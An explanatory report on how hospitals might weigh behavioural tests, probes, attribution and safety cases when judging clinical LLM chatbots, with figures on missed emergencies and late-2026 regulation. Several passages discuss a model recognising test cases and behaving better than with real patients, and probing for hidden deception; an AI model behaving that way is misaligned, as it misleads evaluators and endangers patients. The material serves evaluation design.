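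A gate is a minimum requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) reports a strict example from the British nuclear industry, where any failure in testing is unacceptable, even though statistically more successes can make up for a failure. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, either 4,603 tests without a failure or 6,635 successes and one failure give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

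A strict gate has a cost. Suppose a good model misses 0.2% of emergencies, a bad one misses 2%, and the hospital tests each on 300 emergencies:

| Misses allowed | Good model rejected | Bad model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

A hospital that tolerates no misses will reject the good model almost half the time. It can allow two misses, or keep the zero-miss limit and test more models. It could also distinguish the two models better by using far more cases and raising the limit as the number of cases grows.

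Gates suit results that are closely tied to harm, such as missed emergencies or missing crisis banners. A gate on a probe's AUROC would make less sense, because a model could fail it and still give safe advice. Gates also don't distinguish models that pass narrowly from those that pass easily, so the hospital needs probabilities to express how much doubt remains about a model that barely met every requirement.

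### Bayesian updating when the test may be invalid

In Bayesian updating, the hospital starts with a probability based on what it already knows and revises it according to how well each possibility explains the new evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter way to build safety arguments, similarly argues that evidence is strong only if it distinguishes a claim from its opposite.

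Suppose the hospital believes that a chatbot misses either 0.2% or 2% of emergencies, and puts the probability of the higher rate at 30%. It then tests 300 independent emergencies and finds no misses. A model with the higher rate would manage this with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.0023. For the lower rate, the figure is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 0.55. The probability of the higher rate is now

0.3 × 0.0023 / (0.3 × 0.0023 + 0.7 × 0.55) ≈ 0.002

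It has fallen from 30% to 0.2%, so the hospital has little left to worry about if the test was certainly valid.

Now suppose there is some probability *u* that the test was invalid in such a way that any model would have passed. The LLM judge might have approved every reply, for instance, or the model might have recognised the cases as exam questions and behaved better than it would with patients. The probability that a model with miss rate *m* gets through 300 cases without a miss becomes

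(1 − *u*)(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ + *u*

Putting this into the same calculation gives the following results:

| Probability that the test is invalid | Probability of the 2% miss rate after 300 clean cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 27% |

If there is a 20% chance that the test is invalid, nearly all the remaining concern comes from that possibility rather than from sampling error. The 3/*n* rule would put the miss rate below about 1% after 300 cases without a miss, but only if the test is valid.

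Probing and attribution may be most useful for checking whether the test is valid. Suppose researchers look for signs that the model recognises the test, or that features of the exam format decide its answers. They find nothing in 95% of valid tests, but also in 20% of invalid ones. If they find nothing here, the chance that the test is invalid falls from 20% to 5%, and the probability of the higher miss rate falls from 12% to 4%. If they find a problem, the chance that the test is invalid rises to 80%. The probability of the higher miss rate is then 27%, close to its starting value, so the hospital has learned very little from the 300 clean cases.

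The error rates of this check are invented, and nobody has measured them for clinical models. A behavioural check may also take less work and be more direct. The tester can rewrite the cases as ordinary patient messages, or give the judge replies known to be dangerous. Internal evidence is most useful when it points to a flaw the tester hadn't thought to check for, or when the model might behave well in any test it can distinguish from real use.

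The 20% is also a judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to keep an important role in claims about software dependability, because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). A hospital can repeat the calculation with several values. If the decision is the same at 5% and at 20%, the exact figure doesn't matter.

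### When more clean cases don't help

In the example with a 20% chance of an invalid test, a perfect score on a larger test is weaker evidence that the model is good. After 1,000 cases without a miss, the probability that the model has the higher miss rate is 22%. After 3,000 it is 30%, the same as before the test. Even the good model would be expected to miss about six of 3,000 emergencies, so a perfect score suggests that something is wrong with the test.

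This effect is partly the result of allowing only two miss rates. If the chatbot might be nearly perfect, 3,000 clean cases would be less suspicious. But Littlewood and Wright found the same effect in a more detailed model that allowed for perfect systems. Their model includes a possibly faulty "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each test result is correct. An LLM judge is one such oracle. With one set of starting beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a faulty oracle had become a more plausible explanation for the lack of failures. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to such results.

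Bloomfield and Littlewood use a more cautious calculation, in which they treat the safety claim as false whenever the test's assumptions are false. If α is the doubt that remains when the assumptions hold, and *p* is the probability that they don't, then

doubt ≤ α(1 − *p*) + *p*

For the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, 300 clean cases give an α of about 0.05. With *p* at 0.2, the doubt could be as high as 24%. More cases would reduce α, but the hospital needs a different kind of evidence to bring the bound below 20%.

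### Two methods on the same vignettes

Adding a second method helps only to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood work through a case in which each of two legs has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and leaves 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true. One leg alone gives 81% confidence in the claim. If *r* is the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions, and two sound legs are no better than one, the doubt is at most α(1 − *r*) + *r*. The confidence from both legs together is then:

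| Probability that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

Multiplying the two doubts (0.19 × 0.19) would give 96.4% confidence in the claim. Assuming that two sound legs are no better than one is pessimistic. Bloomfield and Littlewood also calculate an optimistic version, in which two sound legs make the claim certain, and get 97.2%. But this figure requires the two legs' assumptions to be independent, which they think is seldom realistic. Someone who discovers that one assumption is false has probably misunderstood the system and should trust the other assumption less.

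Suppose researchers run a behavioural test and a probe on the same 60 vignettes. If a physician assigned the wrong urgency to an asthma attack, the error will affect both results. If the emergencies are all described in textbook phrases, both the model and the probe will recognise them more easily than they would in real messages. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of giving false reassurance. If these chances were independent, both methods would give false reassurance 1% of the time. But if the vignettes account for 8 of those 10 percentage points, both will do so about 8% of the time. By the formula above, the second method would then raise confidence only from 81% to about 83%.

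The researchers can reduce this dependence by running the second method on new cases, such as messages that patients have sent to the hospital, and having other physicians label them. New cases are needed to confirm a result, but the original vignettes are still useful for explaining it, because finding out why a model missed a particular emergency requires examining what it did with that message.

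Two imperfect lines of evidence can still leave much less doubt than one. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, tests and a formal verification of the software each left 12% doubt alone and 4.5% together. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. But in another example, adding a successful verification to successful tests lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The tests had slightly weakened trust in the specification that the verification relied on, and the successful verification weakened it much further, because a program can also satisfy a faulty specification. Littlewood and Wright accept that some of the beliefs behind this example may be unrealistic.

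### Triangulation between methods with different biases

In research on the causes of disease, triangulation means combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated, so that they are unlikely to fail together (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017, *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*). Agreement between such approaches strengthens a conclusion, especially if their biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions.

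The direction of a bias is often easier to work out than its size. A complete, well-organised vignette probably makes a model look safer than it would be with a rambling patient, so the hospital should take it seriously if the model still misses many emergencies. An adversarial search makes a model look less safe than it would be in ordinary use, so it is reassuring if a determined attacker finds almost no failures. But if the model does well on the vignettes and fails often under attack, the biases alone could explain both results.

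Ahsan and colleagues estimated how gender and race affect a model's predictions of depression risk, both by changing the prompt and by copying activations inside the model. The two methods gave almost the same difference for gender, but copying activations gave a much larger one for race. If, as suspected, changing the prompt understates the effect of race and the strengthened activations exaggerate it, the true difference lies between the two estimates. Both methods used the same 1,000 notes and the same model, so their agreement about gender is weak evidence about other notes or models.

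Lawlor and colleagues argue that when approaches disagree, each approach's biases can help researchers decide what to study next. In the triage dispute, the obvious next step is to add a same-day option to the lettered scale and ask clinicians in which cases same-day care would have been safe.

Triangulation works best if researchers plan it. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches, which can differ in method, population or measurement, and running them together. A hospital could combine a behavioural test on written cases, clinicians' review of replies to its own past messages, and attribution on a third set of cases. It should write down beforehand how each could mislead, because otherwise it will be tempted to look for biases only in the results it dislikes.

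Triangulation helps the hospital choose tests whose results are worth combining, but it can't replace the other rules because it doesn't produce a decision or a probability. The hospital can then use Bayesian updating to estimate how much doubt remains, and gates to ensure that no favourable estimate outweighs a dangerous failure. Averages are useful only for combining results from the same kind of measurement.

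### How a safety case holds the evidence

A safety case puts all of this into a document that other people can check. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual structure, in which a main claim is divided into smaller claims and arguments connect each of these to its evidence. The paper adds that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration advocate such cases for medical devices.

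For the hospital's chatbot, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to sort messages during working hours, with a nurse available. One smaller claim would be that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, supported by the behavioural test. A second would be that the test cases resemble real messages and that the grader catches dangerous replies. Most probing and attribution results are relevant to this second claim because they help assess whether the test is valid. A third would be that nurses notice and correct the remaining errors in time, which requires evidence from outside the model.

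Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, offer a published clinical example. They studied the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It learns from past treatment records and is not a language model. They used AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning systems, and began by defining four hazardous decisions:

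- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid
- giving the maximum amount of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid

For each hazard, they recorded the possible harm, how often it arose, what they changed in the system, the new safety evidence and the remaining doubts. They note in one entry that low blood pressure has no clear threshold, and in another that central venous pressure, which they used to judge whether a patient had too much or too little fluid, is a poor measure of fluid status. A reader can therefore see which assumption each result depends on.

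Festor and colleagues retrained the system with a penalty for hazardous decisions. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made. These counts come from the training data, so they don't show how well the improvement would carry over to new patients. The researchers call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

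Festor and colleagues also used attribution, but applied it to the clinicians' decisions. They trained a separate model to predict which patients would receive a hazardous decision, and used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to find which patient characteristics influenced the predictions. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately. If so, the definition of the hazard counts some reasonable decisions as unsafe, and the comparison may be biased in the AI system's favour. The attribution result is therefore most useful for judging whether the safety test is valid.

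A safety case can also show how quickly confidence falls as claims accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) starts with the claims that rest directly on evidence and works up to the main claim. If the main claim needs five others to be true, each with 95% confidence, and they are independent, the confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the five claims tend to be true or false together, the chance that all are true is higher than 77%, whereas two legs supporting the same claim are less useful when they tend to fail together.

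*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that very high confidence would be hard to reach even for the lowest-level claims, and that several diverse arguments might help. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) goes beyond numerical confidence to consider whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives a deliberate search for objections, and what risks remain. To search for objections, the hospital could ask a second team to argue against releasing the chatbot.

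The evidence can also go out of date. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six kinds of risk for language models in regulated software, including health software, and recommends separate tests for each. One is instability, which can arise when a supplier changes the model, its prompt or the documents it searches without any visible change in the hospital's software. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the old model may also stop working on the new one. The safety case should therefore state which version each result came from and which changes require a new test.

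### Disagreement over the weight of interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much such a case should depend on evidence from inside a model. The argument for giving this evidence more weight is that behavioural tests may never reveal some faults. Barez and colleagues point out that these tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They consider analysis of a model's mechanisms most necessary for finding hidden intentions and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs.

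The argument for giving less weight to an internal analysis that finds nothing begins with how little of a model researchers can currently explain. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose the team had thought there was a 30% chance that such a mechanism existed. If it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would have recognised it on seeing it, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 30% to 23%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much they examined, avoid claiming that a mechanism doesn't exist, and not treat such analysis as sufficient evidence on its own.

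Even a careful explanation can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one group explained how small networks had learned a type of mathematical operation, a second group found that explanation incomplete, and a third found both accounts incomplete. Clinical language models are far larger, and their tasks are much less clearly defined.

Some researchers want a complete account of how a model works before anyone deploys it. Others think this is impractical, and that partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general services. Waiting for full understanding could also delay useful products and take money from other safety work. Barez and colleagues favour allowing deployment once a system meets well-defined practical thresholds, but make an exception for high-stakes fields, which presumably include medicine. Researchers have not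 settled whether better training will eventually make internal analysis unnecessary, but Barez and colleagues expect it to remain indispensable in the near term.

A hospital can decide about a chatbot without settling this dispute, but it needs to know how well a given internal warning predicts dangerous advice. The clinical studies by Basu, Liao, Fraile Navarro and their colleagues did not measure this across models. Researchers could do so by recording the warnings for a few dozen open models and comparing the models' failure rates on new cases. The warning would deserve almost no weight if models with it missed emergencies no more often than the others. If they missed far more, a hospital would have good reason to hold back a model with the warning even if behavioural tests found no problems.

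## The argument for one shared evaluation framework

Researchers who want to compare models need the same cases and the same definition of dangerous advice, but few clinical evaluations share either. The argument for a common framework has three premises:

1. Current evaluations differ too much for anyone to compare their results.
2. Each kind of test misses failures that another kind can find.
3. Buyers and regulators need comparable evidence.

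Proponents argue that if all three are true, developers, hospitals and regulators should adopt one framework. That could mean a shared test, with the same cases and pass mark for every product. It could also mean shared rules about which hazards to test for, how to count failures and what to report, with test cases chosen for each product's use. Most objections to a common framework are to the shared test rather than the shared rules.

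### Results that nobody can compare

Ferreira and Rosa could not pool the results of the 78 studies they reviewed because the measures differed too much. Only 18 studies reported any analysis of bias, and only five compared patient groups that the researchers had chosen in advance. Few checked whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, or how often it declined to answer. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 15.1% of studies of medical language models report how they handled random variation between replies.

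Rates that sound alike can measure different things. Liu and colleagues had physicians score each reply from 1 to 5 for diagnosis, next steps and treatment, and counted a reply as dangerous if any score was 2 or lower. They found that 4.5% of replies were dangerous by this definition. Draelos, Wu and their colleagues used other definitions, so a hospital comparing the rates can't tell how much of any difference comes from the models, the patients or the way of counting.

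Some of this variety is justified, because risk depends on how a hospital uses a model. Missed emergencies matter a great deal in a chatbot that sorts patients' messages and hardly at all in one that drafts billing letters. A triage chatbot is also more dangerous at night if no nurse is there to read its replies. A single test with a single pass mark would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

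Shared rules can allow for these differences. Two hospitals can use different cases and still report the same details: the number of emergencies, the number missed, the model version, the prompt and the method of grading. Medicine already has such reporting rules for AI. Ferreira and Rosa point to CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and DECIDE-AI for early clinical studies. Researchers who follow these rules can study any product, and readers know where to find the details they need to compare studies.

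### What a mix of tests adds

There is weaker evidence that each kind of test finds something the others miss. A behavioural test revealed that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was often missing, and no probe could have found this, because the banner wasn't part of the model. The audit by Liao and colleagues found that "no recent travel" supported unrelated diagnoses. An accuracy score could not have shown this, but a tester who suspected the problem could have found it by editing the travel history. None of the clinical studies described so far found a dangerous error that only a probe or an attribution method could have revealed.

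There is better evidence for combining different behavioural tests. Liu and colleagues gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital, running each case three times at least a day apart. Two emergency physicians on the team scored the 972 replies without knowing which model had written them. The 44 dangerous replies came from 34 combinations of case and model. In 31 of those 34, the same model also gave at least one safe reply to the same case.

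One patient, a 76-year-old man, appeared to have had a stroke, but the blood pressures in his two arms differed, which pointed to a tear in the aorta. Some drugs given for stroke can kill a patient with an aortic tear. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each identified the danger in two runs but recommended such drugs in the third.

A single run of each case would have found about 15 of the 34 dangerous combinations on average (44/3). Both physicians independently classed 41 of the 44 replies as dangerous, so inconsistent grading can't explain most of these failures.

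Liu and colleagues argue that average scores hide differences in safety, but in their data the two models with the highest averages, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also the safest. Those two gave 5 dangerous replies in 324, compared with 39 in 648 for the other four models. The prompts were in Chinese, which may have favoured DeepSeek. Even so, a hospital that saw only the averages would not know that either model could give potentially fatal advice on a case it usually handled well.

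Requiring internal tests would also create an access problem, because outsiders can't probe closed models. A framework that required probing for every model would either exclude many leading products or let their developers assess themselves. If it required probing only where outsiders had access, developers of open models would have to do more work than their competitors, which would give developers a reason to keep their models closed.

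The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised a partial solution in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a model's developer could voluntarily file information about it with the FDA. Companies that build devices on the model could refer to this file with the developer's permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any use, and each company would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

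A developer could put the results of internal tests in such a file without publishing them. But the scheme would be voluntary, and Covington's example of a possible submission is a model card, a short document that describes a model.

A fairer rule would specify the claim that developers must support and let them choose the evidence. For example, every developer might have to show that its model doesn't behave better on tests than in use. The developer of an open model could let outsiders use a probe to look for signs that the model recognises tests. The seller of a closed model could present the same cases as exam questions and as ordinary messages, or give an independent assessor temporary access to the weights.

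### How a shared test can mislead its users

Hospitals need comparable evidence because otherwise a vendor can publish only the test on which its product does best. OpenEvidence dismissed the benchmarks on which general-purpose models could outperform it, and without an agreed measure, a hospital cannot easily tell whether that objection was fair. If every manufacturer submits a different test, regulators also have to assess each test as well as each product.

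However, once products need a passing score to be sold, developers have a reason to improve the score rather than the product. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which misses 2% of emergencies. To pass a public test, a version must catch all 100 emergencies in it, so each has a 13% chance of passing (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the versions make their errors independently, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The company can then sell that version as certified, although it is no safer than the other 19. With 300 emergencies in the test, the chance that at least one passes would fall to about 5%.

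A framework's organisers can limit this by keeping the cases secret, replacing them regularly and restricting the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues took their cases from hospital records, and 53 of the 54 had never appeared online. But if the cases are secret, outsiders can't check the reference answers. In the ChatGPT Health study, a clinician could dispute the urgency level of the asthma cases only because other researchers had the vignettes. As a compromise, organisers could publish each set of cases when a new one replaces it.

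A certificate can also make a hospital less safe if staff check the certified product less carefully. Ferreira and Rosa warn that fluent text can lead people to rely on a model too much, and an official seal could add to this. Suppose an uncertified chatbot misses 1% of emergencies and nurses catch 80% of those misses, so 0.2% of emergencies get through. The hospital replaces it with a certified chatbot that misses only 0.5%, but nurses now catch half of the misses. The share that gets through rises to 0.25%, even though the new chatbot is twice as good. (These figures are invented.)

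A certificate would do less harm if it stated the tested use and version, how many cases were tested and how many failed, and a fixed expiry date. The hospital would still have to measure how many errors its own nurses catch.

### Models that change during the review

Liu and colleagues tested the models between August and December 2025 and published the results in September 2026. By then GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had appeared, so the study's rankings already described older versions. Mahmud Omar, whose group ran the tests with demographic labels, argues that a developer will update a model four times before anyone can finish a randomised trial of it, so he favours continuous, automated testing.

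This objection is strong against a framework that certifies a model once, but weaker against shared rules, because a hospital can apply them to each new version. A computer can rerun written cases overnight, but clinicians need weeks to grade new replies, and a study with human users takes even longer. A practical framework would therefore need a quick test for every update and clear conditions for repeating the slower tests.

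US device regulation already allows for planned updates through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Fox reports in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final.

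Such a plan is harder to write when another company supplies the model and decides when to change it. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. A hospital could ask a vendor for similar terms, such as a fixed model version and a month's notice before any change.

### What the existing frameworks cover

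OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an LLM judge decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the number of points earned divided by the maximum. Suppose the criteria for the 61-year-old's heartburn message give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance and 20 for everything else, such as clear language and sensible questions. A reply that does everything except tell her to call an ambulance would score 67%. OpenAI also offers a harder subset and another limited to criteria that several physicians agreed on. The criteria in the second subset are more reliable, but its score is still an average.

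MedHELM, from Stanford, covers a wider range of work, with 121 medical tasks in five categories, from clinical decisions to administration. It ranks models by how often each one beats the others. A hospital can use the ranking to choose which models to test further, but not to decide whether the best one is safe enough, because a model can rank first even when every model in the group is dangerous.

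Omar has proposed an open platform called ClinSafe, which would test models for bias, invented details and other safety failures. He asked for $25,000 to build it in six months. In an online discussion, he first claimed that clinical AI had no open, standardised and continuously maintained tests, and a commenter pointed him to HealthBench and MedHELM. Omar replied that those benchmarks measure whether a model gets the right answer, while ClinSafe would measure whether the answer changes when only the patient's race, gender or insurance changes.

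The commenter also doubted that most medical questions have agreed answers. If they don't, a benchmark might only entrench doctors' existing habits. Omar replied that he doesn't need a correct answer to see that two identical patients have received different answers. But he accepts that some differences between groups are appropriate, so physicians would still have to agree on which differences those are. Six months of funding also wouldn't pay for the continuous maintenance he says the field lacks.

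Ferreira and Rosa propose the broadest framework, with five dimensions: technical performance, clinical validity, equity, effects on workflow, and governance. They compared it with six existing frameworks and guidelines, including MedHELM. By their assessment, none requires planned comparisons between groups of patients, and none measures effects on workflow, such as time saved or how often clinicians overrule the model. ClinSafe would fill part of the gap on equity.

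They also sort uses into three tiers, with stricter requirements for higher risks. Administrative drafting is in the lowest tier, and drafts that a clinician must approve are in the middle one. The highest tier covers systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. Before deployment, these would need:

- a measure of the model's uncertainty
- a way for the model to decline unfamiliar or ambiguous cases
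- human review and sign-off for every output that directly influences a diagnosis or treatment
- a procedure for reporting and investigating incidents

A chatbot that advises patients at home would belong in the highest tier, but no clinician approves its replies. Applied strictly, the framework would therefore rule out the products that most patients use. Ferreira and Rosa don't argue for this exclusion, though it may be defensible. They also set no pass thresholds, and they describe the requirements as proposals that still need testing in real clinical settings.

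The table compares the five proposals by the kinds of evidence they include.

| Framework | Behavioural | Probing | Attribution | Rule for combining results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Yes | No | No | Weighted average |
| MedHELM | Yes | No | No | Average rate of wins against other models |
| ClinSafe (proposed) | Yes | No | Only through edits to the patient's details | None stated |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | None; separate results for dangerous replies, consistency and types of error |
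| Ferreira and Rosa | Yes | No | No | Minimum standards for each tier, without thresholds |

So a hospital couldn't use any of these proposals to decide what to do if a chatbot passed its behavioural tests but a probe or an attribution method gave cause for concern. Liu and colleagues state that their results don't justify clinical deployment.

### What regulators require in late 2026

The US FDA reviews software only if it counts as a medical device. Covington points out that the August discussion paper leaves open which uses of generative AI meet that definition. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. So the health chatbots that millions of people consult have apparently reached the public without FDA review.

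The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what evidence of safety and effectiveness manufacturers should submit for AI devices in general. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 1 October 2026, include finalising this draft and writing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

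The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding either. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. It also does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

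Still, the FDA's discussion paper shows what a common framework from a regulator might look like. The agency would judge risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also discusses how to weigh under-triage against over-triage, and whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to professionals. But Covington observes that the paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would require.

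Testing would have two stages. In the first, the manufacturer would run benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety, communication and performance in new situations. It would fix the scope, scoring rubrics, expert judges and pass criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). In the second stage, the manufacturer would confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example with past patient data or a shadow deployment, in which the product processes real cases but its output doesn't affect care. Not every product would need a prospective trial.

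Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that manufacturers would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. This requirement fits the evidence that safety can change with the prompt, the retrieval and the answer format. It also limits the role of internal evidence, since a probe's result describes only the model.

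The FDA took the idea of competency tests from how physicians qualify. But a model, unlike most doctors, may pass an exam by using a shortcut that fails with real patients. The second stage therefore matters, especially for products that patients use without supervision.

Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks periodically and have clinicians review samples of replies. This could be a bad trade for rare, severe errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 messages a week, including 100 emergencies, and misses two of those emergencies. Clinicians who reviewed 200 random messages a week would find a missed emergency about once every 25 weeks, during which the chatbot would miss about 50. Monitoring works better for frequent errors,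 or when a separate warning system selects the messages for review.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, but these don't yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A chatbot that counts as a medical device already needs a CE mark under the separate law on devices.

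Hospitals should be careful with summaries of the Act. Articles 9–15 set out high-risk duties, but Ferreira and Rosa's table lists them both as high-risk duties for the top tier and as limited-risk duties for moderate-risk systems.

The United Kingdom is also still working on rules for generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators met at a conference in Boston and discussed their efforts to develop more suitable frameworks. In the meantime, the general rules for medical devices apply. So in all three places, a hospital that wants to use a chatbot now has to set many of the standards itself.

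### The smallest framework the arguments support

The arguments support a short set of shared rules, with local test cases. A hospital or vendor would first state the intended use narrowly enough to test. A tester can work out which messages to collect and which errors matter from "Sorts written messages from adults into four levels of urgency, in English, during working hours, with a nurse reading every reply", but "Supports patients" is too vague for that. The narrower statement also makes it clear when the hospital has gone beyond the tested use, for instance by leaving the chatbot on overnight.

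Next comes a list of hazards. Zhou provides a starting point with six kinds of risk:

- factual errors and omissions
- harmful advice, or advice outside the product's purpose
- breaches of privacy and security
- unfair differences between groups
- changes in behaviour after an update
- deliberate or accidental misuse

All hospitals could share this core and add their own hazards. A hospital with a large maternity unit might add missed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. For each hazard, the list would define what counts as a failure, so that failure rates can be compared between hospitals.

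The required tests would then depend on who acts on the output and what access the tester has. The table gives one possible minimum.

| Who acts on the output | Tests for every product | Further tests with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, on administrative text | Errors and omissions in a sample of the hospital's own documents | None |
| A clinician, after reviewing the advice | Severe errors, repeated runs, counterfactual edits and a check of the grader | Attribution, if the edits reveal an influence that nobody can explain |
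| A patient, directly | The clinician tests, plus whole conversations and a study with human users | Attribution as for clinicians, plus probes for signs that the model recognises tests |

Probing and attribution have a small part in this table, but their part should grow if researchers show that internal warnings predict harm. Where only the developer has access to the weights, the tester would rely on extra behavioural checks.

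The hospital would also set gates in advance for the most harmful failures. The work of Liu and colleagues suggests that a tester should run every emergency case several times and count it as failed if any reply is dangerous. With only three runs, the tester would still miss a failure that occurs in a third of replies about 30% of the time. The tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a tenth of replies. More runs also make it more likely that a good model will fail at least once, so the gate has to account for the number of runs.

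Finally, the framework would name the events that require a new test, including a new model version, a change to the prompt or the retrieval, a new patient group and a serious incident. Since a supplier may change a model without announcing it, the hospital should also retest at fixed intervals.

A full test after every small change would be impractical, but a short one can show whether the full test is necessary. Suppose the hospital sets aside 100 emergency cases and repeats the full test if the updated chatbot misses any of them. If the update has raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2%, the short test has an 87% chance of triggering the full test. If the rate is still 0.2%, there is an 18% chance of running the full test unnecessarily. To reduce that chance, the hospital could use a larger set and allow one miss. It should still investigate any missed emergency that clinicians confirm in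 real use, whatever the result of the short test.
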